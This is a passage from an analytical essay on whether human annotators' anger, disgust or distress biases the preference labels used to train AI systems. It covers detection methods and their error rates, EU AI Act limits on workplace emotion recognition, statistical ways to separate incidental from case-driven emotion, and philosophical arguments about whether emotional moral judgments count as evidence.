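Heart rate and sweating don't depend on how expressive someone is, but they mostly measure arousal, which rises with fear, elation, exercise and coffee as well as anger. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies of bodily reactions to emotion. People's bodies reacted when experimenters induced emotions, but the pattern of reactions did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Data from a wristband could therefore suggest that an annotator was worked up without showing whether she was furious or delighted, and those two states may shift moral judgments differently.

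These methods are also the most expensive and intrusive, because they require a camera or sensor for every rater and someone to look after the recordings. They could also cause some of the stress they are meant to detect. The European Commission warns in its guidelines on prohibited AI practices that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work.

### Timing and work records

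Many annotation systems already store the time of each judgment, so response times take little extra work to collect. An angry rater might decide faster than usual, but so might one who is bored, in a hurry to finish, or looking at an easy pair of drafts. A slow response could mean that the rater was thinking hard or was interrupted. Comparing a rater's speed with her usual speed on similar items rules out some of these explanations, but a change in speed alone can't identify anger.

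Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using work records in a different way, to find raters under conditions likely to cause strain. Their audit would use four kinds of proxy:

- the share of sensitive prompts, such as those about abuse or self-harm, among the items a rater has recently judged
- the length of her session and the gaps between judgments
- the topic of each prompt
- sudden changes in the pattern of labels, especially around events such as new instructions, a new model version or a change in the contractor's policies

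Distressing material might affect preference labels in two ways. In one, an annotator spends the morning labelling violent content for a safety team and is still strained when she compares drafts in the afternoon. Detecting this requires a record of her earlier assignments. In the other, the distressing material is in the prompts and drafts themselves, so her choices should drift during the session as she sees more of it. If her labels stay stable after auditors account for topic, model version and instructions, this second hypothesis looks weaker.

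People may reasonably answer distressing prompts differently from neutral ones, so a fair test compares judgments of similar cases after different amounts of exposure to distressing prompts. Suppose an annotator picks the harsher draft in 50% of wage disputes after a run of neutral prompts and in 56% after a run of distressing ones. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the company would need about 1,100 wage disputes in each condition, which is more than one person is likely to judge.

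Pooling many raters helps less if they share a contractor, a schedule and a stream of prompts. Statisticians allow for this with the Kish design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a cluster and ρ is how strongly their answers correlate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information for estimating an average as 48 independent ones. This value of ρ is illustrative, because nobody has measured it among these annotators.

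Records of earlier assignments are often missing, and even complete records leave out what happens outside work. They can show that someone has just read 30 prompts about abuse, but not that the person had an argument over breakfast. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the proxies do not identify the mechanism behind a change in labels. Work records are therefore better suited to checking whether a dataset has a problem than to deciding which of its judgments came from angry people.

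### How many flagged judgments are angry

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of the judgments it flags as angry, because calm judgments outnumber angry ones. Suppose raters made 100 of 1,000 judgments while angry, and a detector catches 60% of the angry judgments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the calm ones (its specificity). It would flag 60 angry judgments and 90 calm ones, so 60% of its flags would be wrong.

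| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry judgments | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Calm judgments | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 150 flagged judgments are angry, a precision of 40%. Li and colleagues found a similar precision, 38%, for language models across all 28 labels, so the example isn't too pessimistic, although precision depends on how common each emotion is.

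If a fifth of the judgments were angry, as in the earlier wage example, precision would rise to 60%. If only 2% were, the same detector would flag 110 judgments, of which 12 would actually be angry. A company can't work out the detector's precision for its own raters without knowing roughly how often they are angry, and it would probably have to ask them.

Designers can make the detector more cautious. With a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 40%, it would flag 58 judgments, 40 of them angry. But it would miss 60 of the 100 angry judgments, which matters if the aim is to clean up the dataset.

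Because of these errors, an adjustment for anger could slightly improve a group average while making individual ratings less accurate overall. Suppose that anger adds 0.2 points to a penalty rating, the shift implied by Landy and Goodwin's average for disgust, and that the company subtracts 0.2 from every rating the original detector flags. This corrects 60 ratings but makes 90 accurate ones too low, so the total error across the 1,000 ratings rises from 20 points to 26. The average goes from 0.02 points too high to 0.01 too low, because the ratings that are too low now offset those that are still too high.

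### Errors that fall on some raters more than others

A detector's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of raters. Suppose two groups each make 1,000 judgments, 100 of them angry, and the detector catches 60% of the angry judgments in both. If its specificity is 95% for the first group and 85% for the second, it would flag 105 judgments from the first and 195 from the second, even though both were angry equally often. The overall specificity of 90% would not reveal this difference.

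There is some evidence that software that reads faces scores emotions differently by race. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) tested two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue controlled for how much each was smiling. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Nobody knew what the players felt, so these are differences in scores rather than measured errors, and the software is old. Still, it seems unlikely that Black players were actually angrier than white players who smiled as much.

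In Li and colleagues' study, strangers recognised an author's emotions slightly better when they shared the author's age group, gender and race (0.32 against 0.28). The difference nearly disappeared for the seven broad emotion groups, and the study had too few people in each demographic group to show which authors readers misjudged most. Still, the result suggests that a detector trained on labels from a narrow set of readers may be less accurate for people unlike them. Such unequal errors would give some people's values less influence on the trained system.

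To check for this, a company would have to compare the detector's results with raters' own reports and calculate a false-alarm rate for each group. It would also have to record raters' race and gender, which some may not want to provide.

### What EU law allows

The European Union restricts several of these methods. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under this interpretation, a company may look for signs of anger in what an annotator writes, but not in her face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm.

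The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data. That limit comes from the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems, so a court could conceivably read the ban to cover other kinds of data too.

Remote annotators have the same protection as office staff, because the Commission's interpretation covers virtual workplaces, contractors, the self-employed and volunteers. The Commission also reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, limiting them to certified medical devices and to the protection of life and health. Neither general stress monitoring nor burnout detection qualifies, so detecting annotators' emotions to get cleaner training data almost certainly wouldn't either.

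The Commission lets call centres use emotion recognition to train their staff, provided that the results don't reach human resources or affect the working relationship. A company might argue that a filter is similar if no manager sees its output, but the Commission's guidelines don't include such an example.

Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the EU AI Act, so a system could use an annotator's typing to infer that she is tired but not that she is angry, although either might slow her typing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the line between emotions and physical states is thin and that the law leaves the status of moods unclear. It is therefore hard to say whether software may look for a bad mood that remains after an annotator's anger has faded.

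The guidelines on prohibited practices list keystrokes but not clicks as behavioural biometrics, while the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also lists click patterns. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) warns companies that they may not think of such signals as biometric. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft, dated 19 May 2026, isn't strictly binding but will influence regulators. If the Commission applies the draft's list to the workplace ban, inferring anger from how an annotator clicks would be unlawful too. Recording only when she submitted each label looks safer, but inferring anger from the rhythm of her answers would be close to what the ban prohibits.

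The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't protect ordinary users who choose between two chatbot responses. Inferring their emotions from biometric data generally counts as high-risk, which imposes duties on providers and on the companies using the system. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind. Most of the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them.

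A method that the AI Act doesn't prohibit may still break other laws. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and ordered it to stop. From December 2026 a directive on platform work will also apply to people who get their work through online platforms, as many annotators do. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. This could rule out software that looks for anger in these annotators' explanations, and perhaps even an automated system that stores their answers to a question about their mood.

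## Telling emotion caused by the case from emotion brought to it

Even if the company finds a lawful way to learn that the annotator was angry when she entered her 8, it still doesn't know whether she was angry at her partner, at the restaurant owner or at both. To find out, it can measure her anger before she sees the case, ask her what the anger is about, shuffle the order of the cases, or check whether her verdicts on unrelated cases shift too.

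### Measuring anger before the case appears

To find anger that the wage case can't have caused, the company asks the annotator to rate her anger out of 10 at the start of every session and works out her usual score. It treats any excess over that score on Monday as anger she brought with her.

The score measures only how angry the annotator was when she arrived, and she may have calmed down before she reached the wage case. Stronger anger also doesn't necessarily have more influence. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that people usually know what caused an intense emotion and so discount it, but that once it fades into a vague mood, it can affect unrelated judgments because they have stopped thinking about the cause. The annotator might judge normally at nine o'clock with an anger score of 5 and too harshly at noon with a score of 2. The company would therefore have to measure anger several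 times a day.

Asking can also change the judgment, and the effect varies from person to person. Västfjäll and colleagues describe research in which people who put a specific name to their feeling stopped relying on it when they judged their own well-being. In other research, people who believed their mood was biasing them overcorrected. Chronically anxious people, and people who pay little attention to their feelings, kept relying on their mood even after experimenters pointed out its real source. The company could measure the effect on its own raters by asking a random half of them the question and comparing the two halves' verdicts.

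A sensor would avoid the question, but it might register anger that the annotator had already discounted. This is because, according to the same review, after people recognise the source of a mood, their facial muscles continue to show it.

### Asking what the anger is about

After the annotator enters her verdict, the company can ask how angry she is, what she is angry about and how sure she is of the cause. Millgram, Nock and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge About the Source of Emotion Predicts Emotion-Regulation Attempts*, asked 396 American adults similar questions in up to six short surveys a day for a week. Whenever participants had felt something negative in the past hour, they answered "do you know what made you feel this way?" on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (confident), and then described the cause in writing.

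Across 5,466 reports of negative emotion, people did not always know the cause. Those who said they knew it better gave more concrete descriptions, which suggests that their ratings measure something real. But Millgram and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate accuracy from certainty, so an annotator who is sure that the restaurant owner made her angry could still be wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, give a reason to expect such mistakes. They argue that people explain their own responses by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing the mental process that produced the response. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. An argument with a partner is both, so the annotator may well name it, but she is less likely to name a stuffy room or a bad night's sleep.

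The annotator is even less likely to know whether her anger changed her verdict. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays moved towards the view they had defended. But when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as their old one. Similarly, an annotator whose anger raised her rating from 6 to 8 may sincerely believe that she would have given an 8 anyway.

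People can also blame their feelings too readily. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports two studies, one of helping among 809 adults and one of coffee drinking among 112 students. It found that habit predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, yet participants' explanations emphasised inner states. By the same reasoning, an annotator who nearly always picks the harsher draft might blame Monday's choice on her bad morning.

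I would use her answer mainly to find causes that no work record contains. If she writes "row at home", the company learns something it couldn't have found any other way. It learns much less from "the owner", because the wage case in front of her is an obvious thing to be angry about.

### Shuffling the cases

The company can also give many raters the same cases in random order and record their anger after each one. If the wage case causes the anger, anger scores should jump after it wherever it appears. If the annotator brought the anger with her, her scores should be high all morning.

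Suppose she rates her anger 4 after a complaint about library opening hours, 4 after a request for a packing list and 7 after the wage case. Her calm colleagues report 1, 1 and 3. She is angrier than they are each time, which suggests that some of her anger comes from her morning. But the wage case also raises everyone's score, so the case itself probably caused some of it too.

The random order matters because otherwise the effects of a case's position can be mistaken for effects of the case itself. If the wage case always comes at the end of a long batch, or straight after a prompt about violence, some of the anger in responses to it will come from what came before it.

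### Checking verdicts on unrelated cases

All the methods above examine feelings, but the company wants to know whether anger from elsewhere changes verdicts. It can compare the penalties that the same raters give on angry and calm days in cases unrelated to what angered them. If, on days when she has argued with her partner, the annotator is harsher on a landlord who kept a deposit, her anger is affecting cases that did not cause it.

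The wage case shows this less clearly, because raters who are angry at the restaurant owner also think he behaved badly. *Seeing Red*, a study of anger and party loyalty in the United States, describes the same problem with anger at an opposing party.

The unrelated cases should still involve the same kind of wrong. If Seidel and Prinz are right that anger doesn't affect verdicts on purity, purity cases would show no shift even if anger was affecting verdicts on wages.

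A company can't tell from one annotator's verdicts on a single day whether incidental anger shifted them. Suppose such anger shifts verdicts by d = 0.11, the average that Landy and Goodwin found for disgust, and a rater's verdicts on two comparable cases correlate at 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the company would need about 650 raters, each judging one case on an angry day and one on a calm day. It would need fewer raters if each judged several cases per day.

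### Splitting anger into parts

A statistical model can combine these measurements. For the anger E that rater r reports after case c in session s, it is

E = μ + R + C + P + O + ε

where μ is the average anger across all raters, cases and sessions, and the other terms are departures from that average:

| Part | What it captures | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| R, the rater | How angry she usually is, or how high she usually scores | Neither kind of emotion, since it is a lasting trait or a way of using the scale |
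| C, the case | How much angrier this case makes people in general | Integral emotion, provided the order is random |
| P, the pairing | How much more this case angers her than it angers others, every time she meets it | Mostly integral emotion |
| O, the occasion | How much angrier she is in this session than usual, whatever the case | Incidental emotion |
| ε, the remainder | Whatever does not recur, including measurement error | Unclear |

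If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the anger scores:

σ²(E) = σ²(R) + σ²(C) + σ²(P) + σ²(O) + σ²(ε)

The company can then see how much of the variation in its raters' anger comes from cases and how much from bad days.

Researchers already split ratings of faces, voices and pictures in this way. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* treats the rater part as ambiguous, because someone who gives high scores may react strongly or may just prefer the top of the scale, so it uses only the pairing part to measure personal taste. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that personal differences outweighed agreement for complex judgments such as trustworthiness, but not for simple ones such as masculinity. People also agreed more when answering yes or no than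 when using a scale with several points. Simple choices between drafts may therefore hide some of the personal differences that a 0–10 penalty scale would show.

Separating the pairing from the occasion requires repeated measurements. Suppose the annotator judges only the wage case on Monday, and her anger is 3 points higher than her usual level and the case's average effect predict. Perhaps wage theft always angers her that much more than it angers other people (P = 3, O = 0), or perhaps she was having a bad day (P = 0, O = 3). Both explanations fit her single score. A thousand more raters wouldn't settle it, because each new score would also combine the effects of a pairing and an occasion.

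Having her judge more cases on the same Monday helps, because a bad day should raise her scores on all of them, while her pairing with a particular case raises only her score on that case. But the company still can't tell a bad day from a generally angry person until it has seen her on other days, or a lasting reaction to wage theft from a flash of anger until she has judged wage theft more than once. The model in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* also requires repeated judgments, since its terms for repeated exposure depend on images that people rated more than once.

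The occasion on which people are measured can greatly affect the result. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* measured how faithfully 20 caregivers carried out a programme, on two occasions each. Differences between occasions accounted for 12% of the error variance, and changes in how the caregivers ranked from one occasion to the next accounted for another 42%. Anyone who had measured these caregivers only once would have ranked them badly, though anger could vary more or less than this. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* reports Kahneman's similar view that one can identify noise, his term for unwanted variation in judgments, only in a set of judgments.

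### The wage case in numbers

The calculation below estimates how much of the annotator's anger was incidental. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Her usual anger before a session, averaged over 20 sessions | 1 |
| Her anger before Monday's session | 5 |
| Extra anger she brought with her | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Share of such extra anger that remains after a neutral case | 0.75 |
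| Incidental anger while judging | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Anger she reports after the wage case | 7 |
| Anger attributable to the case | 7 − 1 − 3 = 3 |
| Incidental share of her anger above its usual level | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |

The company would estimate the 0.75 from neutral cases, such as the complaint about library hours, by comparing raters' anger before and after the session. The incidental share depends heavily on this number, and would be 33% if half of the extra anger remained and 67% if all of it did. An error of one point in Monday's starting score would move the share to 38% or 63%. For a single annotator, the method can therefore show that both kinds of anger were present, but not much more.

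Three points of her anger are attributable to the wage case, but the case raised her calm colleagues' anger by only two. She may always react more strongly to wage theft, perhaps because she once went unpaid herself, or the argument at home may have made her react more strongly on Monday.

A similar wage case on a calm Thursday would help to distinguish these explanations. If she starts at 1 and rises to 4, the extra point has recurred, so it comes from the pairing. If she rises only to 3, the extra point came from Monday's circumstances. One Thursday score would be too noisy to rely on, so the company would need several.

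If the extra point did belong to Monday, both the argument and the wage case were needed to produce it. The company could reasonably call the point incidental, because it would not have appeared on a calm day. That would raise the incidental share to 67%. The company could also divide the point between the two causes, and the data are consistent with either choice.

The 50% is a share of her anger, not of her verdict, so it doesn't mean that the argument caused half of the two-point gap between her 8 and her calm colleagues' 6. She might want a heavy penalty because of what she thinks the owner did, whether or not she was angry.

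### When the two kinds of emotion mix

The model assumes that incidental and integral anger simply add up. Västfjäll and colleagues found that research had seldom studied the two together, but they identify three patterns in the existing work:

- Congruence, where a mood colours the reaction to the case. A bad mood makes a bad case seem worse.
- Contrast, where a mood or earlier experience pushes the reaction the other way. In one experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one.
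- Addition, where feelings of the same kind sum and opposite feelings cancel out. The reviewers expect this when people don't know where the incidental feeling came from.

They give integral emotion the larger role overall and argue that incidental emotion matters most when the reaction to the case is weak or vague. Some of them had tested this with charitable donations. Participants in a good mood gave more than those in a bad mood when the appeal concerned an unidentified victim. Mood made no such difference when the appeal showed a photograph of a named person, which produces a stronger and clearer feeling.

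That was one study, about generosity rather than blame, and the reviewers call it only initial support. But if annotation works the same way, a bad morning should affect the annotator's verdict on a late refund more than her verdict on the unpaid cook. A company that used dull cases to measure the effect of anger would overestimate its effect on the wage case. It should therefore include some unrelated cases that provoke about as much feeling as the wage case.

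### Distress carried from one prompt to the next

The annotator might start work calm, read a prompt about child abuse and then get the wage case. The abuse prompt caused her distress, so the distress is integral to that prompt but incidental to the wage case. If the company measured her mood only at the start of the session, it would find her calm and wrongly attribute all her distress to the wage case.

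Measuring before every case would catch this but would interrupt her constantly. Shuffling the cases is less intrusive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer unconditionally comforting answers. They point out that such an association would not establish a cause unless researchers separated exposure from changes in the mix of tasks, which a random order does.

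Their prediction also shows that distress need not make raters harsher. It might draw them to the gentler of two drafts, or the contrast with child abuse might make two months' wages seem minor. In either case, a correction that always reduced the penalty would make the error worse.

The company could put neutral cases between a distressing prompt and the next moral judgment. If 30% of the distress remained after each neutral case (an invented figure), a distress score 6 points above normal would fall to 1.8 points above normal after one case and about 0.5 after two. The company shouldn't expose raters to extra distressing material just to measure the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that experiments that induce stress would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

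### Lasting anger from lived injustice

Now suppose the annotator used to wait tables for an employer who never paid her for her last month, and she has been angry about wage theft ever since. A company that relied on timing alone would call her anger incidental because it came before this case, even though it is about the same thing she is judging.

Västfjäll and colleagues would class a lasting emotional reaction to an object as integral. They adopt a distinction between this chronic integral emotion and episodic integral emotion, which arises in a particular setting. *(Bad) Feelings about Meeting Them?*, which studied emotions between social groups, likewise found that anger during an encounter with members of another group is distinct from lasting anger at that group, though the two are related.

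Halperin and Gross (2011), in *Intergroup anger in intractable conflict*, followed a representative panel of 501 people in Israel. Lasting anger towards Palestinians, measured 13 months before a war in Gaza, predicted how angrily people responded to Palestinians during the war, but general negative feeling did not. People with more lasting anger judged the Palestinians' wartime behaviour to be more unfair, and that judgment in turn predicted their anger during the war.

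This suggests a way to recognise lasting anger about a subject. The former waitress should react strongly to wage cases on both good and bad days, but no more strongly than other people to a landlord who keeps a deposit. Her anger would appear in the pairing part of the statistical model. Anger from a quarrel at home should instead raise her scores on everything for a day and then disappear.

The tests can't establish whether her past has made her perceptive or prejudiced. Halperin and Gross measured anger at a whole people, and someone who resents all restaurant owners would show the same pattern as someone who knows from experience what missing a month's pay does. Where such anger came from and whether it deserves weight are separate questions.

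If the annotator passed her old workplace on the way to work, she might arrive angry about wages and stay angry all morning. Her anger would be integral to the wage case and incidental to the landlord case, even though it is a single feeling with a single cause. The company therefore has to classify the emotion separately for each case.

### Disgust at an irrelevant detail

Suppose the description mentions that the cook found cockroaches in the owner's kitchen. Raters were not disgusted before they read it, they can name the cause, and they feel disgusted wherever the case appears in the order. The disgust is integral by every test so far, but the cockroaches have no bearing on what the owner owes the cook.

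The tests fail here because they trace an emotion to the case as a whole, not to the part that matters. The company can address this by removing the cockroaches from the description for a random half of raters. If disgust and penalties are both lower in that half, the detail was raising the penalties, though possibly by making the owner seem generally negligent rather than through disgust. Landy and Goodwin's results suggest any effect of disgust would be small.

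Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant. Cockroaches in a restaurant don't matter if the question is about unpaid wages, but they do if it is about whether the owner should keep his licence.

### Emotion stirred by wording

One description might be that the owner "withheld two months' wages" and another that he "robbed his cook of two months' wages". The facts are the same, but the second will probably make more people angry. The company can also assign these versions at random and compare the anger and penalties that follow. The difference between versions estimates the effect of the wording, and the anger and penalties common to both are closer to a reaction to the facts.

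This works only if the versions contain the same facts. "Robbed his penniless cook" adds the fact that the cook had no savings, which could justify a heavier penalty. Even a name and a photograph can be hard to classify. They contain no information about what the owner owes, but the donation study suggests they can turn a vague feeling into a strong one, and some people would say that understanding the harm requires that strong feeling.

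When the annotator chooses between the two drafts, she is judging the AI system's wording as well as the restaurant owner. If one draft calls the cook's complaint "a minor payroll matter" and that phrase makes her angry, her anger is a reaction to the output she was asked to compare. Rewriting both drafts in neutral language would remove that anger, but also part of what the company asked her to judge.

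## Deciding when emotion caused by the case counts as evidence

Suppose the company has established that the annotator was angry because of the restaurant owner and not because of her partner. Rawls's rule would still exclude her 8 because she was upset. But her anger might show that she understood what two months without pay does to a cook. In that case, her 8 would deserve at least as much weight as the 6s from her calm colleagues. Designers who treat ratings as evidence have to choose between these readings, and philosophers have argued for both.

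### Distrusting a judgment because of its origins

A well-known argument for discounting emotional judgments starts with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think you should divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. But most people think you shouldn't push a very large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, even though that would also kill one person to save five. Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and proposed that the idea of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong negative emotion and the idea of throwing a switch doesn't.

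Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argued that for most of human history violence meant hitting, strangling or clubbing somebody nearby, so people evolved an immediate emotional reaction to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by throwing a railway switch. He saw no moral significance in whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago. He concluded that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the two ways of killing, and that we should respect our intuitions less.

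Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning about the pill removes your justification for the belief without showing that it is false. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection has the same role as the pill. It shaped some of our values without tracking moral truth, so those values are unjustified.

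Some debunking arguments target all moral values and others only a few. Dale and Saad mention one by Wiegman (2017) against retribution. If it succeeds, then in the wage case the annotator's wish to see the owner suffer for what he did loses its weight, but her belief that he should pay the cook does not.

An obvious reply is that natural selection shaped calm moral judgments too. Singer answered that judging five deaths to be worse than one doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past and may be a "rational intuition". Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, finds that hard to believe. Singer also relies on intuitions about cases. As *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out, his argument for giving to famine relief starts from the claim that a man ought to muddy his suit to save a drowning child.

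The psychological evidence is also weaker than it looked in 2005. Singer relied on the finding that people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, which suggested that they had to overcome their emotions. Across all the dilemmas involving close-up harm, approving answers took 6.8 seconds on average and disapproving ones 5.0. But Berker points out that these dilemmas included easy cases, such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building, to which nearly everyone quickly said no. When Greene's team removed such cases, they found no reliable difference in response time. They also found that activity in one brain region associated with emotion predicted *approval* of harming one person to save more, so the company can't assume that its calmer raters are judging without emotion.

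The speed of emotional judgments is also not enough reason to dismiss them as sloppy. Berker argues that you can identify a sloppy shortcut only if you already know the right answers, and people dispute the right answers in ethics. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites James Woodward and John Allman for the view that quick emotional reactions are useful shortcuts.

### Why disgust has more critics than anger

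Singer's argument would apply to any emotion with the wrong history. Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, instead looks at what each emotion is about. She argues that emotions contain thoughts, so we should assess them as we assess beliefs, by asking how reliable they are likely to be on a given subject. Anger contains the thought that somebody has done harm, which is sometimes true and sometimes false, so she thinks we have to judge anger case by case.

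She considers disgust suspect as a type of emotion. It contains the thought that something will contaminate us, which she connects with a wish not to be animals. People then project that thought onto groups such as Jews, women and gay men. Disgust is also an unreliable guide to social danger. Interracial marriage and the mere presence of disabled people have disgusted many people without endangering anyone, while racism and greed are dangerous but often cause no disgust because they are popular.

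Nussbaum also thinks that angry people can give reasons that others could share. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Sanchez, she gives the example of a parent whose child has been murdered. The parent can explain the anger, and anyone who accepts the explanation will come to feel it too. Someone who finds gay men disgusting has no comparable reasons. She does accept disgust as a rough guide to physical danger, so if milk smells disgusting, that is a reason not to drink it.

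Daniel Kelly reached a similar conclusion in *Yuck!* (2011). He argued that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites, and only later became attached to social rules. A system for avoiding poison should be overcautious, because skipping a safe meal does less harm than eating a dangerous one. But the same caution produces many false alarms when people feel disgust at another person's way of life.

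The best-known defence of disgust is Kass's (1998) argument against human cloning, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. Kass concedes that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. But he asks whether anyone can fully justify their horror at incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter, or at mutilating a corpse. Citing the genetic risks of inbreeding seems to miss what is wrong with incest. Kass concludes that widespread repugnance is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that anyone who dismisses it has the burden of proof.

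This argument is better than its critics sometimes allow, because most people would still condemn incest if every reason they gave turned out to be faulty. But it doesn't distinguish incest from interracial marriage, which also once caused widespread repugnance. Putting the burden of proof on critics of that repugnance would have helped keep bans on interracial marriage in place.

Nussbaum trusts anger more than disgust, but Kass says in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial* that repugnance, anger and compassion all contain a "germ of insight". A system built on Kass's view would treat angry and disgusted raters alike, whereas one built on Nussbaum's would examine the angry rater's reasons and discount the disgusted rater from the start.

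Disgust has progressive defenders as well. Nussbaum discusses the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who thinks disgust is essential for perceiving cruelty. Sanchez asked her whether disgust at callousness or subtle racism might help decent people resist them. She replied that such disgust often hides a cruder kind, and that it makes people want to escape a problem instead of fixing it. She said that when American politicians disgust her, she fantasises about moving to Finland. Her second point is about whether disgust is useful, and a rater who wants to get away from cruelty may still have recognised it correctly.

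Excluding disgust altogether would therefore mean taking a side. Mulhall's *Decay Prone*, a review of Nussbaum's book, describes a long-standing suspicion that liberal neutrality is itself a partisan moral position. It would also be difficult in practice, because people often call something "disgusting" when they are angry about it. If the annotator wrote that the owner's behaviour was disgusting, a filter for disgust might discount the anger that Nussbaum would keep.

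### When anger is a fitting response

Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, sets out when anger is "apt", or fitting. There must be a real moral violation, the angry person must know about it, it must be what makes her angry, and her anger must be in proportion to it. Someone who gets angry at everything a friend does isn't aptly angry about his lie. The annotator's anger at the owner appears to meet all four conditions, if he owed the wages and could have paid them.

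Srinivasan separates whether anger is apt from whether it does any good. A victim's anger may make her situation worse and still be apt. An unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more" gives no reason to think the anger is unjustified. Similarly, the unpaid cook's furious testimony may lose him public sympathy, but that has no bearing on whether the owner wronged him.

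She also objects to explaining anger away by its causes. A sexist who calls a woman shrill attributes her anger to her character and doesn't ask whether she has a reason for it. A company with better data could make the same mistake if it works out how much of an annotator's anger comes from her temperament, how her morning went and the case, but doesn't ask whether the owner did something that deserves anger.

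None of this shows that angry people judge more accurately. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty, which has value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. She allows that someone who feels nothing about injustice could still have all the correct moral beliefs. Her argument is therefore a reason to keep the annotator's 8, but not to prefer it to her colleagues' 6s.

Other writers make the stronger claim that anger helps people notice wrongs. Srinivasan quotes Audre Lorde, who described women's anger at racism as an act of "clarification", and names Alison Jaggar among the philosophers who developed the idea. Jaggar's *Love and Knowledge* (1989) calls feelings that conflict with a society's dominant values "outlaw emotions", and argues that they can be the first sign that something is wrong. If everyone in the restaurant trade treats late wages as normal, the cook's anger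 may be the only evidence that they shouldn't. But a man's resentment of his female boss may also conflict with his society's values, so that conflict alone doesn't make an emotion evidence of a wrong.

Sabine Roeser goes further and treats emotions as a form of moral perception. In *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011) she argues that we need emotions to grasp many moral truths, and she has applied this idea to public fears about risky technologies. Someone who is afraid of a new technology may have noticed that nobody asked her consent or that other people get the benefits, neither of which appears in an estimate of expected deaths. Critics usually reply that fear also makes people misjudge the risks themselves, as fear of flying does.

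Paytas (2022) also notes that anger can overwhelm people and impair their decisions, and Srinivasan cites Glen Pettigrove for the view that it damages our ability to reason. These criticisms may apply more to the size of the penalty than to the verdict that the owner did wrong. Anger could help the annotator notice the wrong but then make her think too simply about the penalty, as angry participants did in the experiment by Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock.

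Nussbaum later became a critic of anger. *Calm Down, You'll Make it Worse* (Roux, 2025) describes her later view as denying that anger has any value, in itself or as a means, except for "Transition-Anger", which is closer to compassionate hope and aims at improvement. Her reason is that ordinary anger includes a wish for revenge, which either rests on the false belief that revenge undoes the harm or aims to lower the offender's status. Srinivasan replies that someone whose friend betrays her may be angry and want only that the friend recognise what he did.

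The company could ask the annotator why she chose the draft with the fine and prosecution. If she wants to protect other cooks, even the later Nussbaum has little reason to discount her choice. If she wants the owner to suffer, the later Nussbaum and Wiegman would both discount her choice.

### Four criteria a system could apply

Each position suggests a test that a company could apply to an emotional judgment. The four criteria below draw mainly on Srinivasan's conditions for apt anger and Nussbaum's demand for reasons that others can share.

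| Criterion | Data the company needs | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion fits the facts of the case | What the rater feels, what she feels it about, and the established facts | Fact-checkers for the facts, and someone with moral views for whether they amount to a wrong |
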